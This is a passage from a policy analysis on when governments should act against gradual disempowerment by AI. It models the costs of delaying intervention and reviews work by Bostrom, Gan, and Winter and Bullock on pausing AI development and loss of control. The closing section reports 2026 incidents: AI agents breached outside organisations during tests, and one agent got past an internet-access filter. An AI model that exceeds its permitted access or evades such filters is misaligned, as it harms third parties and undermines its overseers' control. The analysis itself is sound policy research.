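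Poor indicators strengthen this argument, because a government that can't detect the drift also can't tell whether its policy is stopping it. The running example assumes the intervention always works. If it had only a 60% chance of working, the expected loss from acting now would be 12 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, the same as from never acting.

Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours problems that are easy to study. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make harmful statements about a group of people, but subtler biases remain in the associations it makes. Gradual disempowerment is more like those subtler biases. Casper and colleagues also point out that some of the evidence comes from companies that regulation would affect, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They criticise Bommasani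 and his co-authors for not disclosing that five of them had ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

The ozone layer is a better precedent for gradual disempowerment than tobacco is. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should wait for better evidence, but the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence, whereas strong evidence of gradual disempowerment doesn't yet exist. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues also quote. The chance of detecting gradual disempowerment therefore depends partly on whether anyone takes the hypothesis seriously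 enough to test it.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, which restricts what developers can do with AI. They reject it as an argument against process regulation, such as a duty to report incidents, which produces evidence and usually costs much less. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard only to highly committal policies.

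That leaves the case of a costly rule against a harm that may never produce strong evidence. In the running example, if no further news is coming, the intervention is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 12%. A legislature that waited for 50% would need evidence four times as likely in the harmful case as in the harmless one. Staff at four agencies would have to fail the switch-off test described earlier to provide that much evidence, and staff at eleven would have to fail to reach 95%. These counts are too low if the failures aren't independent, and agencies that use the same software would probably fail together.

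## Rising costs and how long a delay can pay

A legislature that waits for strong evidence may still be able to act when the evidence arrives, but at a higher cost. The cost multiplier m measures this increase. A high m is less drastic than permanent lock-in because the legislature keeps the option to act, although that option is worth less to it.

### Why intervening later may cost more

Nobody has measured m for a policy against gradual disempowerment, but there are several reasons to expect it to exceed one, the most obvious being dependence. Once software decides most claims, an agency plans its budget, staffing and deadlines around the software's speed, and claimants come to expect quick decisions. A rule requiring human review would slow the agency somewhat today, but in ten years it could create a backlog that the agency no longer had the staff to clear.

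Lost skills also raise the cost of acting late. A legislature that acts early can assign the reviews to caseworkers the agency already employs, but after a delay it has to pay to recruit and train new ones, with fewer experienced people left to teach them. This cost can rise suddenly, for instance when a generation of caseworkers retires.

Meanwhile, the companies that sell and run the software start to earn income that they want to protect. Before they stop opposing a law, they may demand compensation, which makes the policy more expensive, or exemptions, which make it less effective.

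Lead times matter even if prices stay the same. Suppose a review office takes three years to set up, and a harmful drift, once visible, does damage of 4 a year until the office opens. A government that started early enough would avoid this damage. One that waited until the drift was visible would suffer damage of 12 on top of the 12 it pays for the office, so m would be 2.

Costs can also fall. Auditors may get better tools, and a legislature can copy a law that has worked elsewhere. If m is below one, a government gains by waiting even if it learns nothing. The assumption that m is above one therefore needs its own evidence, just as a value for q does.

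### How far the cost can rise

In the running example, with certain detection and no lock-in, acting now costs 12. Waiting means paying 12m with probability 0.2, where m is the factor by which the policy's cost rises during the delay. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 2.4m, which is less than 12 as long as m is below 5. In general, waiting is cheaper in expectation as long as m is below 1/p, where p is the probability of harm. If that probability were 0.5, waiting would be cheaper only until the policy's cost had doubled.

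Imperfect detection and lock-in lower the limit. If detection is 80% likely and lock-in 20% likely, waiting costs

0.2 × [0.8 × (20 + 0.8 × 12m) + 0.2 × 100] = 7.2 + 1.536m,

which reaches 12 when m is about 3.1.

A government that never notices a harmful drift loses 100, and so does one that notices it too late. The two risks therefore affect the result only through s(1 − q), the chance that a government facing a harmful drift notices it in time. The break-even value of m is:

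break-even m = [D − (D − K/p) / (s(1 − q))] / K

| Chance of noticing a harmful drift in time | Waiting pays until the cost has risen by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 4.2 |
| 64% (the case above) | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 45.5% | 1.0 |

As the chance of detection falls, the limit drops slowly at first and then quickly. A government with good monitoring has room to underestimate how fast costs will rise. If its chance of noticing the drift in time is only 50%, waiting becomes a mistake once the cost has risen by about two thirds. The limit is also lower if the policy can be repealed. If the government can recover half the cost of an unnecessary intervention, acting now costs 7.2, and even with certain detection, waiting is better only until the cost has tripled.

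These results concern a policy of fixed size. In *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, Viscusi (1988) studies how large an irreversible policy should be. If costs don't change over time, irreversibility is a reason to start with a smaller policy than a myopic planner, who ignores the future, would choose. This doesn't hold in general when costs change. For example, if expanding the policy later carries a fixed cost, the best initial policy can be larger than the myopic one, smaller, or the same size.

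For example, if every expansion of a review office requires a new law and a new round of hiring, a legislature may do better to build a large office in one step than to enlarge a small one twice. Viscusi also finds that if a policy's benefits grow over time, the best initial policy is at least as large as the myopic one. That would apply to an office that protects people against a worsening drift.

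### Whether to wait a little longer

A government usually decides at each budget whether to wait a little longer, rather than choosing once between two dates. Suppose it has a constant chance λ per year of learning whether the drift is harmful, and that this chance is the same in either case. If the drift is harmful, there is also a chance h per year, called the lock-in hazard, that intervention stops being possible. The cost of intervening grows by K′ a year, and r is the discount rate.

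Now compare acting today with waiting a short time and then acting, unless the drift has turned out to be harmless. Per year of delay, the government has a chance of λ(1 − p) of learning that it doesn't need the policy, which saves K. Paying later also saves rK. Against this, it has a chance of ph of losing the ability to intervene, in which case it loses D instead of paying K, and the policy becomes more expensive by K′. The government should therefore wait as long as:

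λ(1 − p)K + rK > ph(D − K) + K′

News that the drift is harmful doesn't appear on the left, because the government would have acted anyway.

With a λ of 0.3, the truth takes a little over three years to emerge on average. Without discounting, the left side is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 12, or 2.88 a year, which is 24% of the cost of the policy. If the cost grows by 24% a year, the gain from a short delay disappears even without any risk of lock-in. If it grows by 10%, or 1.2 a year, a lock-in hazard of about 9.5% a year offsets the remaining 1.68. If learning were slower, with only a 5% chance a year of finding out the truth, cost growth of 4% would end the case for a short delay.

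The rule compares acting now only with a short delay. If it favours the delay, acting now can't be the best choice, but if it doesn't, a longer wait may still be better than acting now. A government that acts after a few months will usually have learned nothing, and in four cases out of five it pays for a policy it didn't need. A government that waits until it knows whether the policy is needed avoids that mistake. The table compares these two approaches, still with a λ of 0.3. It assumes that the drift does no damage before lock-in and that the government never pays more than 100 for the policy.

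| Annual growth in cost | Lock-in hazard at which a short delay stops paying | Lock-in hazard at which waiting for the truth costs more than acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 36% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 24% | 0% | 30% |

The last column strongly favours waiting because it assumes that the truth will keep emerging at 30% a year. If the truth never emerges, a government that waits until it knows the truth will never intervene, at an expected cost of 20. Nobody knows how well any indicator would detect a loss of influence, so the stricter limits in the middle column are the more prudent guide.

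The rule can also overlook the value of information that arrives late or gradually. If a large trial will report in two years and reveal nothing before then, the rule assigns no value to a one-month delay, although waiting for the trial could be well worthwhile. The same happens if signs appear only when the drift is harmful, as in the two-period model, because reassurance then comes only from seeing no sign over time. If a harmful drift produces a sign at a rate of 30% a year, it takes about two years without one to lower the probability of harm from 20% to 12%, the level at which a policy costing 12 stops being worth adopting. Until then, a government that hasn't seen a sign would adopt the policy anyway, so waiting slightly longer appears useless.

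Rising costs can eventually make a government less willing to act even if it has learned nothing. If the cost of the policy grows 10% a year, it passes 20, the expected loss from never intervening, after a little over five years. From then on, a government that still puts the probability of harm at 20% would not intervene without further evidence. Its reluctance would result only from the delay, though officials might see it as prudence.

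### Bostrom's case for a short, late delay

Two models from 2026 address how long to delay AI itself. Delaying AI is closer to intervening early than to waiting in the running example's sense.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below about 97%.

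The length of those future lives explains most of this result. If life expectancy after a successful launch is 60 years instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk is 33%.

People could also postpone the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at x and declines at a continuous rate a. The annual death rate is d₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and d₁ after it (1/1,400). The delay that maximises expected life is then:

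delay = (1/a) × ln[x(d₀ + a) / (d₀ − d₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table applies it to two starting risks.

| Annual reduction in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
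| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, because people die in the meantime and the launch is hardly any safer, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. When safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk of extinction has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start.

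Bostrom varies several assumptions to see how they affect the optimal delay. Discounting future years of life usually lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the extra centuries. But if life after the launch is much better than life today, discounting can shorten the delay because impatient people want the improvement sooner. Diminishing returns to additional years lengthen the delay. None of these changes produces long delays in most cases.

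He then lets the speed of safety research vary over time. Before the most advanced systems exist, researchers can study only their predecessors. Once these systems exist, he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, and then diminishing returns. A pause is therefore most valuable after developers have built the systems but before they release them widely. In many versions of the model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and speeding up earlier development to reach that stage sooner can be worthwhile.

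If researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than set a fixed date. The tests in his model are crude and mainly identify the most dangerous systems. A system with a 10% risk of causing extinction passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. The tests still improve the expected outcome if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

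Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and attempts to control it can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. In terms of the running example, acting early could raise the cost of acting later. Computing hardware may also keep improving during a pause, so that development restarts at a more dangerous speed. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

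### Häggström's objection

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects mainly that the model gives no weight to future generations, although many people living today care about them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He notes that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and replies that young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents.

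Häggström also argues that the model replaces people's preferences with a measure of their well-being. He doubts that many would accept a substantial risk of everyone's death in return for a thousand years of life. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

His most personal criticism is that the limits Bostrom sets on his argument act as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. This is only partly fair. The paper's subtitle refers to existing people, and Bostrom says early on that he leaves the impersonal perspective, which would count all possible future generations, for later work. But he also sums up his findings in a practical slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which is easier to remember than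 the assumptions behind it.

The objection to the valuation is stronger. Assigning a large value to future generations would make extinction count as a much greater loss and could justify far longer delays. The short delays therefore depend mainly on a moral assumption, which more precise estimates of safety progress would not settle.

### Gan's risk ceiling and development deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the danger of AI development and how long it is delayed. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A leading AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual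 task. At full speed, getting from the first to the second takes 18 months.

Danger comes from two sources. State hazard comes from the models that people already use, and it accumulates with every month those models stay in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model. It depends on how far the company advances, whatever its speed. Slower development therefore adds state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. The monthly hazard is:

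(state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard. Research done now also protects people from later models, so the value of a short pause is the safety knowledge it adds times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard during the pause. At the start of the period, a month's pause reduces the total hazard by about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. After about 16 months, the value becomes negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. Like the rule for a little more delay, this calculation compares neighbouring dates, and Gan warns that such comparisons don't rank distant ones.

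The regulator promises to keep the combined monthly hazard from three leading companies at or below a ceiling of about 0.049, and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up. Without safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, it would need 17.2 months to reduce the hazard to the ceiling. It has 30 months, so the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

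Gan also describes a policy that can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. For a year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research, and then it follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this policy leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At 69% productivity, the policy leaves an 8% risk. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Over the first two years they lose all of it, because they get no services until development is complete in month 30. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

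The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of permissible delay come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and rest on judgement. The group's judgement that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to about 40% also sets how productive safety research is in the model. Gan says the figures show what those judgements imply and are not estimates. Other forecasters have put the risk of an AI takeover this century at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

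Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a long pause is best at the beginning, even if safety research becomes three times as productive during the period. If, instead, half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best start moves only to the third month. When both happen together, the best start is about halfway through, in the tenth month. A late pause is therefore best only if research becomes more productive near the end and early research goes out of date.

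### What carries over to gradual disempowerment

The most useful result for gradual disempowerment is that the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. If safety research achieves nothing, one slowdown that Gan considers raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. A delay to new AI systems would have a similar weakness if agencies and firms kept automating with existing ones. It would help more if governments used the time to train reviewers, preserve skills and secure revenue that doesn't depend on AI.

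The deadline can also be calculated the same way here. If a country needs 2,000 trained reviewers and can train 400 a year, training them takes five years, and it can't have full human review in three, whatever law it passes. The government has to decide five years before the last date at which the policy would still work, on the evidence it has then.

State hazard describes part of the problem reasonably well, since a government that has stopped relying on its citizens may have less reason to listen to them each year. Step hazard fits less well because in Gan's model the danger of an advance doesn't depend on its speed, whereas institutions need time to adapt. When job losses are spread over thirty years, workers can retrain, organise and vote for new protections in a way they can't when the losses happen over three. Slowing AI down could therefore reduce structural harm even if it did nothing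 for technical safety.

Bostrom's advice to pause late doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment. He recognises that AI may arrive gradually and expects his reasoning to hold anyway. This is plausible for technical safety, since researchers learn more from a system they can examine. But gradual disempowerment happens through adoption, which has no launch date. By the time advanced AI is used across the economy, dependence, lost skills and organised beneficiaries may already have made it harder to intervene.

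His valuation doesn't carry over either. The risk in his model is extinction, so a future in which people live very long lives without any influence counts as a success. Adding a penalty for lost influence would hardly change the result. Even if disempowerment were certain, and people valued a year without influence at only 3% of a year today, 1,400 such years would still be worth more than the 40 they have now. The model is of little use for weighing influence against a longer life, because length of life outweighs almost everything else in it.

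Gan's risk figures don't apply to gradual disempowerment because they describe a loss of control over AI systems, and people could lose their influence even while AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends once development is complete, but gradual disempowerment could continue long afterwards. And repeating the development path is easy only because computing power quadruples in a year, while the number of experienced caseworkers grows much more slowly.

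Some of the policies Gan compares could have opposite effects on the two risks. One is a pause in which the company stops all research and uses its computing power to serve customers. In Gan's scenario, this pause reduces the risk of catastrophe if it comes early enough. But it would also make more AI available to the firms and agencies that are replacing people, which could speed up the loss of influence in the running example.

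## Partial measures that keep later choices open

Delaying a full intervention is worth more if the government uses the time to prepare. It can take partial measures, which are cheap early steps that improve later information or keep later action possible without committing the government to the whole policy. For example, a benefits agency could test every year whether its caseworkers can still decide claims without software, and keep enough of them in practice to train others.

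### What a partial measure is worth

Suppose that in the running example there is a 50% chance of detecting a harmful drift during the wait, and a 30% chance that the drift makes intervention impossible (s = 0.5 and q = 0.3). If the cost of intervening doesn't rise, waiting has an expected cost of 13.8, so acting now, at 12, is better. Now suppose that a measure costing 1 raises the detection probability to 80% and lowers the lock-in probability to 10%. The total expected cost becomes:

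1 + 0.2 × [0.8 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 12) + 0.2 × 100] = 8.3

That is better than acting now or simply waiting. The table shows how much each of the two effects contributes, leaving out the price of the measure.

| What the measure changes | Chance of noticing a harmful drift in time | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 13.8 |
| Lock-in only | 45% | 12.1 |
| Detection only | 56% | 10.1 |
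| Both | 72% | 7.3 |

Better detection alone saves 3.7, about twice the 1.8 saved by reducing lock-in alone. Even if reducing lock-in had been free, it would not by itself have made waiting the better choice. Together they save 6.5, more than the sum of their separate effects, because a government benefits from being able to intervene only if it knows that it should.

With these values of p, D and K, the cost of waiting is 20 − 17.6 × s(1 − q), so the factor with the larger proportional increase lowers the cost more. Detection matters more here because s rises by 60% and 1 − q by only 29%. But a government that already monitors well and is losing its experienced staff should spend on the staff first.

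The measure would be worth buying at any price up to 4.7. At a price of 1, it would still be better than acting now even if the cost of the full intervention tripled during the wait. But it is the best choice only if it raises the chance of noticing a harmful drift in time from 35% to about 51% or more. If it raised the chance to only 45%, the total cost would be 13.1, and the government should have acted now.

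### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a whole strategy out of such measures. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and they want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate it well. Their case rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years.
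2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The last assumption separates Winter and Bullock from Rinehart, who thinks regulators keep their option to act simply by not using it. Winter and Bullock think governments don't yet have much of an option to keep, because they lack the experts, secure testing and legal powers they would need.

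Most of their measures are meant to give governments better information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts about their models, which outsiders can check, while reporting rules make companies send more sensitive facts to an agency. The burden can be small. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They would then add audits and protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law.

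Governments also need people who can interpret the information they receive. Winter and Bullock want the US to give its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a firm legal basis, more money and a wider mandate. They say the UK's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times as much funding, and that even the UK spends far too little. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

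Flexible definitions keep a law from going out of date. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, China's DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million, excluding earlier research, on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system. This shows how quickly a fixed threshold can miss the models it was meant to cover. A legislature must pass a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency can update a regulation much faster. Winter and Bullock concede that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and that the fixed threshold probably reassured small companies.

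They apply the same reasoning to laws that forbid regulation, which can be as hard to undo as regulation itself. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced it with a federal law any time soon.

The strategy is "radical" because of the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are high enough for governments to fund almost anything that might help, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money. The running example doesn't support this, because higher stakes on their own are a reason to act outright. If the loss were 200 instead of 100, waiting would cost 13.9 with the measure described above, so the government should spend 12 on the full intervention instead. Their second assumption is a better argument for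 building capacity. The example assumes that the intervention works, but a government that doesn't know which policy would work gains a good deal from being able to find out.

The measures would also need adapting to gradual disempowerment. They focus on companies that develop the most advanced models, whose reports wouldn't show whether a benefits office could still decide claims without AI. To show that, agencies and large employers would have to report which decisions they had delegated to AI and how many of their staff could resume making those decisions.

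### Industry, political will and state power

One objection is that this strategy suits the AI industry, because it postpones restrictive rules and puts most of the cost on taxpayers. Some leading companies have asked for audits themselves. Bullock (2026) replies that capable regulators would benefit both companies and the public. If public demand for regulation suddenly grew, companies might prefer a government that could respond in a competent and targeted way. He tells people who want strict rules now that the strategy is still better than the status quo, and that they can support it while campaigning for more.

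These replies are reasonable as long as governments carry out both halves of the strategy. A company benefits from every year without restrictions, whether or not the government uses that year to hire experts. If a legislature accepts the advice against overregulation but never pays for the capacity, the result is ordinary waiting, which costs 13.8 in the example.

That could easily happen, because even modest measures need political will. The Biden-era reporting rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the order behind it, and a Senate bill to set up federal evaluations has been treated as symbolic. Winter and Bullock reply that the alternatives are even less realistic. They note that California and New York have passed transparency laws, but see no near-term chance of a treaty banning the development of the most advanced AI. The comparison is fair, although those state laws mainly require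 companies to publish documents they were already producing voluntarily.

A more capable government could also misuse its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock don't recommend wider emergency powers. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic because of its position in a contract negotiation. As safeguards, they propose legislative oversight and a law limiting officials to AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They consider reporting duties, evaluations and hiring hard to abuse.

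Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, is less sure. In *Import AI 456*, Clark agrees with all the recommendations but warns that a sufficiently motivated government can turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined. This warning is especially relevant here because people fear, among other things, a state that no longer needs to listen to its citizens. A partial measure's flexibility can add to the problem by preserving the government's freedom to act while reducing the public's. For example, an agency that skips public consultation can change its rules faster, but citizens lose one of their ways of influencing it.

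### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

A government can also limit how fast AI spreads while the government learns about its effects. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. Learning by scaling up is dangerous because the company can't scale back down, while learning by waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good.

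In each period, the regulator caps how far the company may scale the technology, and the company may choose any scale up to the cap without penalty. The regulator bases the cap on the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and revises it as evidence arrives. For example, it might let agencies automate 10% of claims in the first year, and allow 25% in the second only if checks on the first group went well.

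The company may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks. Suppose that further scaling would gain 40 if the technology is good and lose 100 if it is bad, and that the company receives the whole gain but bears only half the loss. If the company privately puts the chance of a bad outcome at 30%, continuing has an expected gain of 13 for the company but an expected loss of 2 for society. At 50%, the company expects to lose 5 and stops, which spares society an expected loss of 30. Whenever bad news leads the company to stop, society would want it to stop too.

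The paper's first theorem depends on this. If the company scales up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stays below the cap, it must have learned something that makes caution better for society too. So whatever the company knows, and however much it likes risk, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator decided, and no other policy can guarantee more. This guarantee is about the worst case, so a regulator that knew the company's motives and information might do better with a different policy, such as a tax.

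The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A tax or threat that seemed sensible at first may no longer seem so once the technology has spread or the regulator has learned more, and a company that expects this can exploit it. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the full guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. The results also hold if people can make a bad technology safer over time, for example by building institutions, provided this doesn't become easier at larger scales.

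Both theorems assume that the regulator wants what is best for society, can see how far the company has scaled the technology, and can enforce the cap completely. The regulator also needs useful information, because the theorems guarantee only that society does as well as it would under a regulator with that information. If the regulator's indicators can't detect a loss of influence, it will keep raising the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

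The model assumes that a company always loses something when society is harmed, even if it loses less than society does. This fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because a firm that sells automated decisions may earn more as people lose influence. Its willingness to stop below the cap would then no longer be a sign of danger to society. The cap could still restrain the firm, but the theorem wouldn't cover this case. Thousands of agencies and firms also decide separately how much to delegate, so a regulator would have to limit their combined progress rather than one company's.

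### Approval beforehand or reversal afterwards

A regulator can require approval before anyone uses a system, or allow its use and reverse that decision later if the system proves harmful. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren have studied this choice for company mergers. An authority that judges a merger in advance has to rely on forecasts. If it waits, it can see the effects, but by then the companies are harder to separate.

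Suppose that in the running example a prior test would reject 60% of harmful projects and, by mistake, 10% of harmless ones. The test is free, and rejecting a project costs 12, the same as the intervention. If nobody ever reverses an approval, the expected cost is:

0.2 × (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 100) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 12 = 10.4

Relying only on later reversal costs 13.8 without the partial measure and 8.3 with it. Reversal costs less than testing first if the chance of noticing a harmful drift in time is above about 55%. A government can also do both, which would lower the cost to 7.9 even with the original 35% chance of catching a mistake later, provided that the two checks don't miss the same cases.

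That condition is hard to meet for gradual disempowerment. Testing a system before its release and later reviewing the agency that uses it could both miss a shift in who holds power. Winter and Bullock also argue that governments are bad at predicting technology, citing a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They reject a regime that would allow only systems already proven safe, and it is probably impossible to prove that a system won't contribute to a society-wide loss of influence. Prior approval makes the most sense for the steps that are hardest to reverse, such as closing the last office that still decides claims by hand.

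### Rules that take effect or expire automatically

Winter and Bullock recommend if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. A legislature could decide today what evidence would bring a human-review rule into force and settle the details in advance. It could then avoid starting a political fight when it needed to act, which should lower both the probability of lock-in and the harm from acting late.

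An automatic trigger can also go off when nothing is wrong, a possibility the running example has so far left out. If a is the chance of a false alarm when the drift is harmless, false alarms add 0.8 × 12 × a, or 9.6a, to the expected cost. The partial measure then remains better than acting now only if a is below about 38%. The week-long test without software, described earlier, would be too crude to trigger the full intervention because staff would fail it in 60% of harmless cases. It could still trigger a smaller response, such as an inquiry.

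A sunset clause instead makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. If the clause always ended an unnecessary policy and recovered half its cost, acting now would cost 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the partial measure. To keep that advantage, the legislature would have to recognise a harmless drift and let the law expire at least 77% of the time, but Winter and Bullock warn that regulation tends to be stickier than people expect. Letting the law expire when the drift is harmful matters more. Even if every unnecessary law expired, the advantage would disappear if there were more than a 6% chance of that mistake.

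Automation could increase that 6%, since companies that profit from delegation would know when to lobby. A legislature could avoid this by putting the expiry date on the permission to delegate, so that an agency's right to automate a kind of decision would end after, say, five years unless the agency showed that its staff could still make such decisions. If the legislature then failed to act, the default would favour human involvement.

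### Pilots with a condition for ending them

A government that doubts whether it can run a large review office can start with a small one. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the model of companies adopting AI, a small first step, or pilot, is better than waiting if it costs less than the expected increase in the value of the later decision. In the main example, full deployment costs 2 and the pilot costs 0.12. Deployment returns the firm's capability multiplied by the quality of the available AI, which is 1 today. Without a pilot, capability is 0.8, so deployment pays only if AI quality reaches 2.5. The pilot raises capability to 1.2, which lowers that threshold to about 1.7.

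If the firm expects AI quality to reach 1.8 on average, and the system it installs today would capture only a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and immediate deployment is worth −0.098. If the system would capture four-fifths of the improvements, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable, because the firm can still decline to deploy. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper's author works for a firm that invests in AI. The model treats what the firm will learn as known in advance and largely leaves out competition.

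For a government, the paper is useful mainly for its emphasis on learning that stays valuable after a pilot ends. A trial of human review in one region, for example, should leave behind trained reviewers, a workable procedure and an estimate of the cost per claim. The paper also recommends deciding beforehand which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot, since without such a rule it can become a permanent expense.

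The paper's other main recommendation, modular systems in which a firm can replace one AI model with a better one, applies less well to an agency. Being able to change suppliers would make the agency less dependent on any one company, but it wouldn't bring back the caseworkers. Modularity could even speed up their departure by making early adoption more attractive.

### The training pauses of 2026

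In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies took short, reversible steps after serious incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward, on hold until 28 August.

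At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

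A pause of this kind is a partial measure. The company keeps its models, staff and computers, so it can resume if the danger proves smaller than it feared. It loses some time and revenue, but much less than it would by abandoning the project. One pause may not be enough. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company stopped that run and announced a much wider pause. The companies also chose when to stop, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive.

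A quick response to these incidents was possible because each began at a particular time, involved identifiable systems and crossed a boundary that the company had set or the law protects. An organisation outside the company could also notice that it had been attacked. People could decide that something had gone wrong without first agreeing on a theory of how AI affects society.

Gradual disempowerment may never trigger a rule that takes effect only after an incident, even if the drift is harmful, because no single step needs to cross a boundary. When an agency automates another tenth of its claims, for example, it acts lawfully, and many claimants get their decisions sooner. An unrelated scandal might trigger the rule instead, and the government would then be responding to the wrong problem.

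A more promising trigger would be based on how well a country could still reverse course. Suppose it needs 2,000 people who can decide claims without software. A law could stop further automation whenever fewer than 2,500 pass an annual test, which would leave time to train replacements. Nobody would have to prove that automation had caused harm. Agencies might train a few people just to pass the test, so inspectors would need to choose whom to examine and use real cases. Such a law would protect working skills better than it would protect citizens' political influence, because nobody has a comparable way to measure how much a government still depends on its citizens.

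## Rivals, informed companies and deciders who lose the power to act

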